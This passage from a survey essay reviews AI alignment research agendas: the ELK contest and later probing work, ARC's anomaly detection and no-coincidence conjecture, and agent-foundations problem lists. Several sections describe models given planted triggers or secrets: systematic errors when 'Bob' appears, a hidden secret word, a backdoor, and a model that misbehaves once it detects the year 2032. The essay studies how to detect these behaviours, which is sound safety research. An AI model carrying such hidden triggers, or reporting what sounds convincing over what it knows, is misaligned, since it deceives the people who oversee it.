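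Entrants who didn't win could also learn quickly why their ideas failed, whereas a doctoral student might wait months for such a clear answer from a journal. One entrant had proposed training many reporters and testing them on random inputs. Human simulators were supposed to be more common than translators, so the reporters that behaved unusually might be the honest ones. A commenter below the results pointed out that there are enormously many ways to modify a simulator so that it behaves differently outside the training data. Most of the unusual reporters would therefore be modified simulators. The entrant agreed that the idea was a dead end.

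The contestant who criticized the worst-case standard recalled that some people didn't understand the purpose of the game. They asked whether ELK was the whole alignment problem, and where the predictor would come from if nobody could yet build such a system safely. The contestant also remembered weekend retreats on ELK and guessed that at least 100 people, and quite possibly more than 500, had worked on or discussed it.

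Nobody seems to have counted how many entrants kept working on the problem, although some clearly did. Jacob Hilton, who won two of the first-round prizes, later joined ARC. Sam Marks, who won the largest prize, $20,000, went on to study how to get information out of language models. Vikrant Varma, who co-wrote another winning proposal, became a critic of one of the main methods for doing so. These people are the easiest to notice, so their careers say little about what share of entrants stayed. The contest also gave entrants little that a university would recognize, and a thesis committee would have had trouble evaluating a $5,000 prize for a proposal that the judges had then refuted.

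### From the worst case to average performance

People kept posting about ELK after the prize money ran out, but less often. LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* page, which collects posts about the problem, listed 100 by May 2025. Of these, 56 date from 2022 (nearly half of them from January to April), 20 from 2023 and 11 from 2024. ARC was moving on by November 2022, when Christiano began writing about how to detect and explain unusual reasoning inside a model. Many of the later posts by others are about experiments on language models.

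These began with a preprint from December 2022 by Collin Burns and three co-authors. They looked inside existing models rather than training a reporter to answer questions. They searched for a pattern of activity that gives a statement and its negation opposite values, so that if the statement gets 90 percent, the negation gets 10. Truth has this property, and the method doesn't require people to label any statements as true or false. *Article Review: Discovering Latent Knowledge (Burns, Ye, et al)*, posted on LessWrong, called the preprint exciting news because the reviewer thought a solution to ELK would dwarf every other achievement in AI safety. The same reviewer posted reservations five days later.

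Human beliefs have the same property, a difficulty that someone who had played ARC's game would have seen. A person who thinks a statement is 90 percent likely usually thinks its negation is 10 percent likely, so a pattern that recorded what people believe would pass the test just as well as one that recorded the truth. In 2023, Varma and colleagues proved that patterns unrelated to knowledge can pass it too. That same year, the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that methods of this kind failed to carry over to new statements in quite basic ways. By then, academics who had neither written the problem nor worked for ARC were studying it, though not in the form ARC had posed.

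The research group EleutherAI credits ARC with the problem on its own project page, also titled *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, and asks the more practical question of how to find out what information a model contains without relying on what it says. Alex Mallen, Nora Belrose and two colleagues published a test of this in 2024. They trained language models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. They then trained probes, simple statistical tools that read a model's internal activity, to recover the correct answers anyway.

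Mallen and colleagues measured how reliably a probe ranked true answers above false ones. The models' own answers did worse on this measure when Bob was mentioned, and the best probe recovered 89 percent of the difference. It recovered 75 percent on questions harder than those it had learned from. These results are encouraging, and another team can try to beat them, which would be hard to do with a round of the builder's game. But scoring a probe this way requires known answers, and ELK matters most when people don't have them. Researchers can imitate such situations by keeping the answers to harder questions out of training. This cannot show that a probe will still work once a model knows things that no person knows.

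A method from 2025 looks more like the reporter in the vault. Adam Karvonen, Marks and colleagues trained language models, which they call activation oracles, to answer questions in plain English about the internal activity of other models. In one test, the other model gives hints about a secret word but has learned never to say it, and the oracle has to name the word. The best oracles matched or beat earlier methods of reading internal activity on all four main tests. ARC would still ask whether an oracle reports the other model's latent knowledge or just gives answers a person would find convincing. Success on these tests makes the second explanation less likely for present models, but a breaker could still describe a future model for which it was true.

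### A formal version in 2026

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, returned to what could go wrong in principle. ELK lacked a precise framework, so they supplied one. It uses diagrams that show which variables influence which, including the AI system's answers and the score it receives for them. In their terms, an answer is truthful if it matches the world and honest if it gives the value that the system considers most probable. A system that puts the chance of sunshine at 70 percent is honest if it answers "sunny", even if the day turns out cloudy. A solution to ELK is a training strategy that produces a system that is honest and performs as well as possible however its environment changes.

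One of their examples is a model that learns from an engineer's judgments to say whether code is correct. If the engineer makes mistakes during training that follow a learnable pattern, every model that performs as well as possible will imitate the engineer and so be dishonest. If the engineer makes no mistakes in training but would miss subtle faults in other code, imitation is still a risk, because a training strategy based only on performance may produce either the honest model or the imitator.

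The result about a perfect engineer is close to what Christiano and colleagues had already argued with their two reporters. It follows almost directly from the definitions, since a strategy that is indifferent between two models might produce either. The paper's title overstates the result, which does not establish how likely the imitator is or rule out strategies that examine a model's internal activity, an approach ARC had recommended to contestants in 2022.

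The definitions are probably more useful to a student than the theorem, because an outsider could use them to check a proposed solution without asking ARC. Friedl and colleagues obtained them partly by assuming that the system and the people describe the world with the same variables. This assumption excludes the case in which the translator's dictionary grew to 200 pages, and with it much of what ARC found difficult. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge this, ask what it would mean to answer honestly about something missing from one's own picture of the world, and suggest relaxing the assumption in future work.

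People still use different standards for when ELK would stop being a problem. The answer to the forecasting question *Will ELK still be a major problem by Oct 20, 2026 (according to me)?* will be no if somebody finds a worst-case solution that is fairly easy to use, if somebody shows conclusively that ELK is easy in practice up to at least superhuman AI, or if researchers identify a much simpler subproblem as the one that matters and turn to that instead. The person who asked the question will decide whether any of these has happened.

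## ARC's later problem statements about explaining neural networks

After the ELK report, ARC's preferred idea was to examine why a model's predictions fit together. By November 2022 ARC was working on little else. That month Christiano wrote ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which described how this idea had led to the prior question of what it means to explain a model's behavior.

### From the diamond to explanations

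When the predicted footage shows the diamond staying in its vault, millions of pixels have to be consistent across several angles and over time. Something in the predictor must produce such a specific pattern. In a predictor that simulates physics, the reason might be that light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the predicted footage looks the same, but the arrangement of atoms was not stable, so the normal reason no longer applies.

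Christiano called the search for such cases mechanistic anomaly detection. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. Christiano wanted to find inputs that the model handles in an unusual way, even if they look ordinary. He proposed roughly this procedure:

1. Collect situations in which the diamond appears safe and tampering is very rare.
2. Find an explanation, made of separate parts, of why the model so often predicts a safe-looking diamond.
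3. Choose a small number ε that is larger than the share of tampering in the data. Consider every selection of parts that still accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behavior.
4. For a new input, check whether all of these selections account for the safe-looking diamond. If one of them does not, treat the input as suspicious.

This can be too cautious. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the original data, a clever new defense against a robber is as unfamiliar as tampering, and the procedure may flag both. Christiano hoped to tell them apart with a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. A successful defense keeps the diamond safe, so it still affects both the camera and the plate in the usual way. But he mostly set this idea aside because whether it worked would depend on what explanations turned out to be.

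ARC's problems, like those on MIRI's list, depended on one another, and much of the plan had to wait for the answer to one question. ARC spent about a third of its research time on defining explanations and another third on using them to detect anomalies. The remaining problem was to find explanations for real models, and Christiano thought there was a good chance that nobody could.

Christiano also suggested experiments that could start immediately. In one, a researcher trains a model to behave normally except when a secret trigger (a backdoor) appears. A detector then has to recognize the inputs on which the trigger causes the model's behavior, and researchers can easily tell whether it works. He thought such projects were better targets than ELK itself, because existing models pose hard anomaly-detection problems but not hard instances of ELK.

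Other researchers took up this part. In *Empirical mechanistic anomaly detection*, Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels published their own list of experimental projects. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston and colleagues (2025) tested many kinds of detector on language models deliberately given quirks. Some detectors did very well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. Experiments like these don't need a formal definition of explanation, so they did little to settle the question ARC had put first.

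### The presumption of independence

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu looked for a definition by studying how mathematicians estimate things they cannot prove. Their main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13.

A random whole number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. Nobody knows how to prove how often x and x + 2 are both prime. Without a reason to think that one being prime affects whether the other is, it is natural to multiply the two probabilities, which gives 1/(ln N)². The estimate is then about N/(ln N)² such pairs up to N. Near 10,000, the chance is about 1 in 9 for a single number and 1 in 85 for a pair, so the estimate for the hundred numbers after 10,000 is about one pair.

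There are actually four, partly by chance and partly because the estimate leaves something out. If x is a prime greater than 2, it is odd, so x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3, 5 and so on lowers that chance. Together, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30 percent. Without a proof, nobody can rule out another correction that changes the estimate completely.

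The same method wrongly assigns a probability of 100 percent to there being infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1. One number in each such pair is even, so 2 and 3 are the only example. The accuracy of this kind of estimate depends on which relationships people have noticed so far.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu wanted a program that reasons this way, which they called a heuristic estimator. It would take a precisely defined quantity and a set of arguments about it, and return a best guess. Unlike a proof checker, which establishes nothing until it receives a valid proof, it would always have a guess and would revise it as people supplied better arguments.

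A logical inductor also assigns probabilities to unproved claims, but it would give weight to an argument like the one about twin primes only after many such arguments had led to accurate predictions.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu listed six properties that a heuristic estimator should have. For example, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates, and repeating an argument should not change the estimate. These properties rule out some simple proposals, such as always guessing the midpoint of the range that people have proved possible. If A and B are each either true or false and nobody can prove anything more, each of the four combinations has a probability between 0 and 1, so this estimator gives each a probability of one half. Those probabilities add up to 2, but they should add up to 1 because exactly one combination must be true.

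The researchers suggested starting with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple operations on 0s and 1s. In their example, the last gate outputs 1 if exactly one of two earlier gates does. Each earlier gate outputs 1 with probability 3/8. If the two were independent, the last gate would output 1 with probability 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8, or about 47 percent. The real figure is 25 percent, because the two gates share an input. A good estimator should start at 47 percent and lower its estimate when somebody points out the shared input. Their best estimator could make use of such information, but it often returned probabilities below 0 or above 1.

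They asked readers for three things:

- any estimator that has all six properties
- an estimator that accepts as many intuitively valid arguments as possible without accepting spurious ones
- better estimators for the output of a circuit.

These are definition-seeking problems, although Christiano, Neyman and Xu said more than MIRI had about how to judge an answer. Two of the six properties are informal, since they depend on whether an argument is "irrelevant" and whether there is any reason to think two quantities are related. They also had no definition of "spurious". Instead, they proposed presuming that an argument is bad if it produces a large revision in a case like twin primes, where such a revision would be a major discovery in number theory. They planned to test proposals on a private collection of such cases. Accuracy on a single case would prove little, because a valid argument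 can make an estimate worse by chance. For example, learning that one of three unknown numbers is +1 raises the estimate of their total, even if the other two turn out to be −1.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

In 2025, ARC published a problem statement that was much closer to a conjecture. *A computational no-coincidence principle*, by Eric Neyman, starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's remark that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11 percent of the digits of π were 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect somebody to find out why.

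Neyman's version concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate can be run backward, so different inputs always give different outputs. For a whole number n, let C be a reversible circuit whose inputs and outputs are strings of 3n bits. C has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that some algorithm V, whose running time is polynomial (it grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length), takes a circuit C and a string of advice π and meets two conditions:

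- For every C that has property P, there is a π, of length polynomial in the size of C, such that V(C, π) = 1, meaning that V accepts.
- For 99 percent of random reversible circuits C, there is no such π.

To make "random" concrete, Neyman suggests n² layers of n gates each, with randomly assigned wires. Each gate acts on three bits and is equally likely to be any of the 40,320 reversible operations on them.

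A small case shows why P looks like a coincidence. If n is 3, the circuit acts on 9 bits, and 64 of its inputs end in three zeros. A random output ends in three zeros with probability 1/8, so if the 64 outputs are treated as independent, the chance that none of them does is (7/8)⁶⁴, or about 0.0002. (The exact figure for a random one-to-one mapping is about 0.0001, because outputs can't repeat, so each one that doesn't end in three zeros leaves fewer such outputs for the rest.) That is small enough to be suspicious, but so many 9-bit circuits exist that some must have the property by luck. For general n, the chance is roughly e^(−2ⁿ). By n = 20 this is about e^(−1,000,000), and there are far too few circuits of the size Neyman describes to expect even one to have the property by luck.

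Some large circuits have property P anyway. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns n final zeros into n final ones, and the advice only needs to state this. The conjecture is that every circuit with property P has some structure that short advice can describe, even if it is much less obvious.

V may sometimes accept circuits that lack property P. Among circuits that leave the first n bits unchanged and thoroughly scramble the rest, about 37 percent should have P, with no further reason anyone could give. V has to accept all of those, so it will probably also accept the ones that lack P. This is why the second condition allows for exceptions.

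Neyman arrived at this wording after earlier versions had failed. In the first version, the coincidence was that a circuit outputs 1 on every input. A verifier could detect this without advice by trying a few random inputs, and many random circuits output 1 on every input anyway. The second version concerned circuits that never output a string of zeros. Sampling might not detect that property, but ordinary random circuits still did not behave enough like random functions. Reversible circuits appear to solve that problem. ARC had also tried counting triangles in graphs, where the principle turned out to be true for an uninteresting reason.

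The final statement is either true or false as worded, but what ARC wants to know is less definite. Neyman wrote that ARC was "not wedded to our particular formulation" and would want to revise it if somebody found a clever verifier that worked by sampling. He thought the conjecture was more likely to be true for unsatisfying reasons than false for unsatisfying reasons. A student could therefore prove it and find that ARC had moved on to another version. A disproof would be more likely to matter, since ARC said it might lose faith that neural networks are explainable and change direction.

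Neither proving nor disproving the conjecture is a reasonable goal for a thesis. Computer scientists use NP for the yes-or-no questions in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and coNP for those in which every "no" has one. Most doubt that the two classes are the same. If the 99 percent in the conjecture were 100 percent, it would be equivalent to the claim that NP and coNP are the same. The actual conjecture is weaker, so it could be true even if they differ. But disproving it would show that they differ, which would also solve the famous problem of whether P equals NP. Neyman suspects that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can't prove it, because nobody could rule out a circuit that is a counterexample by extraordinary luck.

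Someone might achieve a more modest result by disproving the conjecture under the assumption of another widely believed conjecture, or by proposing a specific V that experts find convincing, which Neyman considers realistic. In a later discussion, Neyman pointed out that a disproof might show that every V misses some circuit without giving an example. He also reported that ARC had experimented with small reversible circuits. When it generated circuits with property P in a way that a commenter had suggested, the reason they had the property was obvious from looking at them.

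### What outsiders did with the conjecture

The most substantial outside response came from Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) at the University of Texas at Austin. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, they proposed replacing circuits with neural networks, which are what ARC wants to understand. The rare property they chose is that no input from a given set makes all of a network's outputs negative. As with circuits, this is a coincidence only if random networks give nearly independent outputs for different inputs.

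Dunbar and Aaronson worked out when that happens. A common activation function, ReLU, changes negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone, so its average output is positive. In a deep random network that uses ReLU, any two inputs become more alike with each layer. Subtracting that average, about 0.4, each time makes them less alike. More generally, in suitably scaled, wide enough networks, the outputs approach independence exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero. The analysis relies on an approximation for wide networks, and the width may have to grow exponentially with depth. It provides a new setting for the conjecture but does not settle whether the conjecture is true.

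Other attempts were less formal. The LessWrong post *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* showed that, with an extra assumption, a slightly weakened version of the conjecture implies much stronger ones. A reply questioned whether there was reason to believe the assumption. Another reader, in a web note called *refuting NCP*, expected the principle to hold for many systems for "dumb reasons" and to fail in general. The note contains attempts to refute several variants, which its author later marked as ones that "don't count". The conjecture was clear enough for strangers to try to refute it, though they could still address the wrong version.

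### Competing with sampling

Later in 2025, ARC adopted a different goal, which was to estimate a network's average output by analyzing its structure, and to do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation. Sampling is the method most people use, and it means running the network on many random inputs and taking the mean. In ARC's *Competing with sampling*, Neyman admitted that ARC had previously had "no particular benchmark" for deciding whether its estimates were good enough.

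Sampling is hard to beat for estimating the probability of common events, but it is nearly useless for very rare ones. Suppose a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Finding a single case would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knew the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately, with about three million samples in all, and multiply the results. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Ordinary tests would be unlikely to reveal the abnormal behavior, even though it would become common once that year arrived.

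Neyman called the new goal the matching sampling principle. Every type of network should have an estimator that can use an explanation of any particular network of that type, with the explanation at most a constant factor longer than the network. Given the time needed to sample N inputs, the estimator's squared error should be no larger than sampling's, which is the variance of the output divided by N. The explanation could then simply state the answer, so Neyman added a second input that varies the question and required the estimator to do well on average over random questions, using the same explanation for all of them.

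The estimator also has to be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Neyman illustrates it with a network that outputs 1 on all hundred inputs checked so far, when the only available argument suggests an average of 0. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/2ⁿ, counting only the hundred known cases among the 2ⁿ possible inputs, until it received a structural reason to expect the same output on others. Neyman wrote that ARC's opinions about what counted as mechanistic were strong enough to guide its own research. They are less useful to an outsider who wants to know whether a solution would qualify.

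The principle did lead to narrower problems that ARC could solve. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks that alternate between multiplying by weights and applying an activation function. The weights are random but known, and the task is to estimate the network's average output over inputs drawn from a bell curve.

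Calculus gives the exact average output of a single ReLU neuron with a standard bell-curve input, 1/√(2π), without sampling. For larger networks, Wu and colleagues carry a summary of the distribution from layer to layer. The summary is made of quantities called cumulants, which describe the average of each neuron, how pairs of neurons vary together, and sometimes relationships among three or four neurons. Longer summaries are usually more accurate in wide networks, but they take more computation.

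On networks 256 neurons wide with two hidden layers, the best versions had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling for the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, they had 10 to 100 times less. With eight, the versions that tracked four-way relationships began to do worse than sampling. The researchers also proved that, for any fixed depth and small enough errors, their method eventually beats sampling by a factor that grows with the width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, which don't include ReLU, but they believe it can be extended.

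The results for rare events are the most relevant to safety. Using as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1 in 5,695 with a relative error below 30 percent. With the same computation, sampling does worse than always guessing zero. But these results are for random networks, and the networks that could cause a disaster are trained. Using the estimates to train a small network to copy another was slightly less efficient than the standard method.

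Their paper ends with open problems about networks that are very deep, narrow or trained, and about inputs from real data. The question of whether any method can match sampling on a deep network is trivial if taken literally, because sampling itself is a method. It is interesting only if limited to mechanistic methods, and "mechanistic" is still undefined.

ARC avoided this difficulty in its next contest by scoring the results. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) invites people to estimate the average outputs of random networks within a computing limit, using any method and unlimited help from language models. The warm-up networks had eight hidden layers, a depth at which ARC's own methods struggle. Later rounds were to have at least $100,000 in prizes. An entrant's account, *predicting a network without running*, describes 32-layer networks and puts the total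 prize money above $150,000. ARC said its earlier prizes had been either more pedagogical or less central to its agenda.

Entrants could measure most of their progress without asking ARC, which had been impossible in the ELK contest. One entrant published a record of 69 failed lines of research, with the measurements that led to abandoning each. ARC still uses its own judgment for some prizes. According to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC will give $10,000 in the first phase and $20,000 in the second to the method it thinks most improves understanding. It is less interested in methods that depend heavily on sampling or finely tuned constants, so a method with a winning score may not be what ARC is looking for.

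One entrant said trained networks would motivate them much more. AIcrowd, the company that runs the contest with ARC, describes trained networks as the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard". ARC is betting that methods for random networks can be adapted as training changes the weights. If they can't be, entrants could solve the contest problem completely and still contribute little to the original one.

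### Applying the four tests

ARC's problem statements have changed about as often as MIRI's. ARC was asking about heuristic estimators in late 2022, reversible circuits in early 2025, and sampling later that year. But ARC explained the changes, and work on an earlier problem could remain useful, because the methods have lasted better than the problem statements. For example, Wu and colleagues' method comes from an appendix to the 2022 paper, and they present their result as progress on the later principle.

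Few outsiders have worked on the formal problems. *Heuristic explanations*, the *Shallow Review*'s page on this agenda, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time people work on it, and most of those it names have worked at ARC. One of them, David Matolcsi, wrote a series of posts on obstacles to the agenda after leaving, and ARC drew attention to the series on its blog. This suggests ARC is open to criticism, but the series is weaker evidence of outside interest than Dunbar and Aaronson's paper.

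As the problems have become narrower, people have come to agree more on what would count as a solution. Nobody can say exactly when a heuristic estimator accepts enough good arguments, but the 2026 contest has rules that let those who accept them rank any two entries. The no-coincidence conjecture falls between these two because it is stated precisely but ARC might still revise it.

Some evidence suggests that universities will give credit for this work. Gabriel Wu, a former ARC intern, wrote his undergraduate thesis on estimators that model a network one layer at a time, with a faculty adviser from outside ARC. He did most of the research while visiting ARC, so he could ask the people who had posed the problem what they meant. Wilson Wu, one of the four joint first authors of the 2026 paper, had a US government fellowship for graduate students, but he too worked with ARC.

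## Agent-foundations problem lists compiled by individuals and funders

In May 2023, Matt MacDermott posted *Some summaries of agent foundations work*. He had intended it to be a comprehensive literature review with a list of open problems, but "It turns out that's pretty hard to do!" he wrote. The draft had sat unfinished for long enough, so he posted it as it was and hoped somebody else would write the overview.

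MacDermott had done this work as a trainee in the MATS program, so he was much like a doctoral student trying to find out which problems were still open. He sorted eleven lines of research under nine headings instead of listing open problems. Four of the headings came from "Embedded Agency," MIRI's 2018 framework, and concern how an ideal agent ought to reason. He added five about agents as they actually are: what counts as an agent's actions and observations, what is inside it, how it relates to its future self, whether it contains smaller agents, and how to find agents in practice. He wasn't convinced that these divisions were the natural ones.

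His summaries suggest one reason the open problems were hard to list. In two of the research lines, Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant try to define where an agent ends and its environment begins. Critch looks for a set of variables that approximately separates the inside of an organism from the outside, so that all influence between the two passes through those variables. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames allow many divisions of the same world. Suppose Alice and Bob are deciding whether to order pizza. If they count as one agent, that agent can make sure they eat at home, but Alice can't if she is the agent and Bob is part of her environment. An open problem about Critch's boundaries may have no obvious counterpart in Garrabrant's frames, so anyone who compiles a list has to choose a framework or word the problems vaguely enough to suit several.

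### The lists of 2023 side by side

Other people also wrote lists that year. A researcher asked online for unsolved problems in alignment to combine into a shared collection, and John Wentworth replied with his questions about how agents work. They cover topics such as thermodynamics, why organisms that can't move don't evolve nervous systems, and what kinds of government would form among minds very different from ours. Alex Altair's *My research agenda in agent foundations* has a much shorter list. He chose problems whose solutions could plausibly reduce the risk from AI and that he could plausibly solve with his own tools, mainly probability, computability and the theory of systems that change over time. In *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?*, three researchers discussed how to strengthen the field.

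The table compares the four lists. Each entry counts once, even if it contains several questions, and a broad heading with questions beneath it doesn't count. An entry asks outright for a definition if its wording requests a definition or the right mathematical language, type or data structure. An entry matches one of MIRI's fifteen problems from 2014 if both concern the same difficulty, even if one is much broader. The last two columns rest on judgment, and another reader would probably classify a few entries differently.

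| Source | Entries | Entries that ask outright for a definition | MIRI's 2014 problems with a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacDermott | 9 | 2 | 8 of 15 |
| Wentworth | 86 | 22 | 4 of 15 |
| Altair | 9 | 2 | 1 of 15 |
| The dialogue | 0 | 0 | 0 of 15 |

The third column uses a stricter standard than the earlier classification of MIRI's problems, which also counted questions whose answers would depend on a definition. Nearly all of these entries would qualify under that looser standard. For example, Wentworth asks how to detect optimizers inside a larger system, which nobody can do reliably without first deciding what an optimizer is. In twelve of his questions, he asks for the right or natural language for discussing something. Altair comes closest to a conjecture when he asks how to prove that a process which optimizes successfully in many different worlds must build a model of the world it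 is in, though "successfully" and "model" still need definitions.

MacDermott's list overlaps most with MIRI's because he borrowed four headings from MIRI researchers. His heading on embedded world-models covers naturalized induction, multi-level world-models and both problems about logical uncertainty. His decision theory heading covers the two problems about counterfactuals, and his robust delegation heading covers the two about trusting other agents. Wentworth's questions overlap with naturalized induction, ontology identification, multi-level world-models and the theory of counterfactuals. Altair's only match is domesticity, since he asks whether a powerful optimizer could have an inherently limited domain. He left out decision theory partly because MIRI had already covered it and partly because it had never interested him much.

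The 2018 categories therefore lasted better than the 2014 questions. A community wiki page, also called *Agent foundations*, likewise takes most of its short list of "fundamental confusions" from "Embedded Agency." But a heading is much easier to inherit than a problem, because two people can use the same heading for years without agreeing on a statement that either could try to prove.

Five of MIRI's problems have no match on any of the lists: corrigibility, utility indifference, ambiguity identification, operator modeling and normative uncertainty. All five are about correcting an AI system or getting it to do what people want. Scope partly explains their absence. One commenter on the dialogue argued that agent foundations should study how goals work in general, and that questions about what humans want belong to another field. Still, all three compilers left out utility indifference, even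 though academics took up the closely related shutdown problem.

The 2023 lists overlap more with one another than with MIRI's. Seven of MacDermott's nine headings and six of Altair's nine problems match questions on Wentworth's list, although a list of 86 questions is likely to match almost anything. Only three of MacDermott's headings match problems on Altair's list. All three authors wanted to know what separates an agent from its environment, what an agent must have inside it, and how to tell whether a system contains one. They mostly agreed about the subject, but no problem is stated the same way on all three lists.

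The participants in the dialogue were more concerned about who would work on such problems. They considered what to do with $500,000 and two capable full-time staff. One suggestion was to reverse the usual mentoring arrangement and send junior alignment researchers to assist senior academics in fields such as information theory, so they could look for a connection together. One participant knew of no good introduction an academic could use to justify a project on agency. Another argued that money wouldn't persuade academics, who would need to see that a problem was tractable, interesting and approachable with the methods they had spent years learning.

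A commenter objected to the emphasis on alignment problems, arguing that stressing particular problems before anyone knows the basic concepts could lead everyone to think alike and miss surprising facts about agency. The commenter cited Shannon, Darwin and Faraday, who explored openly before they had theories. This is a reasonable argument against making everyone work from one list, but it is less helpful to a student who has to explain to a department what the exploration is for.

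### Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

Vanessa Kosoy has kept up a list for years and proved theorems from it. A mathematician affiliated with the Technion in Israel, she first described her agenda in 2018 and then rewrote it as *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). She starts from five gaps in the theory of ideal agents like Hutter's AIXI:

- AIXI needs unlimited computation.
- Nothing guarantees that it does well in any particular world.
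- Its goals can concern only what it observes.
- It judges how simple a theory of the world is from its own point of view, whereas physicists judge the underlying equations.
- It doesn't tell anyone which real systems are agents, or what they want.

Kosoy divides some of these into subproblems and proposes at least eighteen numbered directions for research. Soares had argued that adding people to an alignment research program doesn't help much. Kosoy replied that her program had "a variety of shovel-ready problems" that people could attack in parallel. The nonprofit ALTER announced a prize for work on them.

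Some of Kosoy's questions are almost precise enough to be true or false. One is a conjecture about repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose players usually choose the better strategy but sometimes choose a slightly worse one. Against someone who always defects, a player who starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move loses only in the first round, so some players will do this. Once enough of them do, copying is much better than always defecting, because two copiers cooperate forever. Kosoy conjectures that something similar happens in any repeated game if the players' strategies are simple machines with enough memory. However, her statement has question marks in brackets where she hasn't decided which games and machines it should cover.

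She also updates the text. She notes next to one direction that a model she had named was already in the literature under another name, and next to another that Foster and colleagues had made significant progress she hadn't known about when she wrote it. These notes resemble the updates in the second edition of the Kirby list, and they save students from working on problems that are already solved.

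Kosoy's password-guessing problem shows how a precise example can lead to a search for a definition. Learning theorists measure an agent's regret, the reward it loses compared with an agent that knew its environment from the start. She wanted a guarantee that regret would stay modest whenever the environment was simple to describe and the agent could always get from one situation to another fairly quickly.

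A computer terminal might give a reward only after someone enters the right password. A 20-bit password adds about 20 bits to the description of this environment, and an agent that knew the password could enter it in 20 steps. But there are about a million possible passwords, so an agent without the password needs about half a million attempts on average. Each extra bit doubles that number. No learning method can avoid this, because the terminal gives no hint of the password.

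The guarantee Kosoy wanted is therefore impossible, but it seems wrong to blame the agent. She suggests treating the password as randomness rather than as something an intelligent agent should be able to learn, and measuring only how quickly the agent learns the structure of its environment. This requires a definition that separates structure from randomness. She points to an existing one from information theory and sketches the guarantee that might follow, but the definition has a parameter that someone would have to choose.

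Other researchers have found this problem independently of Kosoy. According to one of her later notes, Ronca and De Giacomo encountered it while studying how to learn environments with memory. They assumed that an agent acting at random has a high probability of reaching every situation, which rules out long passwords. Kosoy considers the assumption too narrow but an interesting place to start. This is encouraging for a student, because reinforcement learning theorists could recognize progress on the problem whether or not they cared about alignment.

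### Worlds too large for the agent's hypotheses

A second part of the agenda, nonrealizability, has attracted more work that refers to Kosoy by name. Standard learning theory often assumes that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses. An agent that is a small part of its world can't meet this assumption. For example, if Alice and Bob each try to predict the other by simulating them, neither ever finishes.

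Kosoy's answer, developed with Alexander Appel under the name infra-Bayesianism, is to allow hypotheses that leave some matters unspecified. MacDermott's example is a person who is 99 percent sure that an animal is a dog but has no idea whether it is friendly. The person's hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions that give "dog" 99 percent. The person judges each action by its lowest expected value across these distributions. If patting a friendly dog is worth 1, patting an unfriendly one −10 and walking past 0, the person walks past.

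Philosophers and statisticians had studied sets of probabilities for decades, and Kosoy points out that her rule for updating them is equivalent to one by Gilboa and Schmeidler, which gives researchers outside the field a familiar starting point. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compares her approach with that older tradition and implements a simple version of her approach in working agents. The main result, stated in the title, isn't very surprising, because infra-Bayesian agents plan for the worst case and classical ones usually plan for the average. The implementation may be more valuable than the comparison, because other people can run it.

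*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) uses an earlier result of Kosoy's about data that follow a rule only in part, such as a string of digits in which every second digit copies the one before it and the others follow no computable rule. A person would soon notice the copying, but Solomonoff's ideal predictor can fail to become permanently confident about it, because it looks for programs that produce the whole string. Kosoy represented the copying rule as a set of probability distributions, one for each way the other digits might behave. She proved that for any countable collection of such partial rules that meets certain conditions, there is a forecaster whose predictions come to match every rule in the collection that holds.

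These papers show that people can use her theorems, but not that anyone has taken over the list of problems the theorems came from. Kosoy still does much of the recruiting herself. Video lectures from 2024 and calls for trainees from 2025 and January 2026 link to her *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list*, which she has used to teach MATS scholars. Her agenda isn't yet an inherited problem list because she is still working on it, and nobody knows whether anyone would maintain it if she stopped.

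### From a search for a definition to a theorem

Much of the agenda depends on finding what Kosoy calls a frugal universal prior. It should favor simple hypotheses, as Solomonoff's predictor does, and be rich enough to describe the real world, but an agent should be able to compute with it. This is a definition-seeking problem, and a student would struggle to know where to begin. Kosoy (2026) made progress in *Stringological sequence prediction I* by narrowing the problem to strings of symbols with no randomness.

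Her narrower question is whether some measure of a string's complexity allows fast and accurate prediction. The predictor guesses each symbol before seeing it. It should make few mistakes on strings of low complexity while using little memory and computing time.

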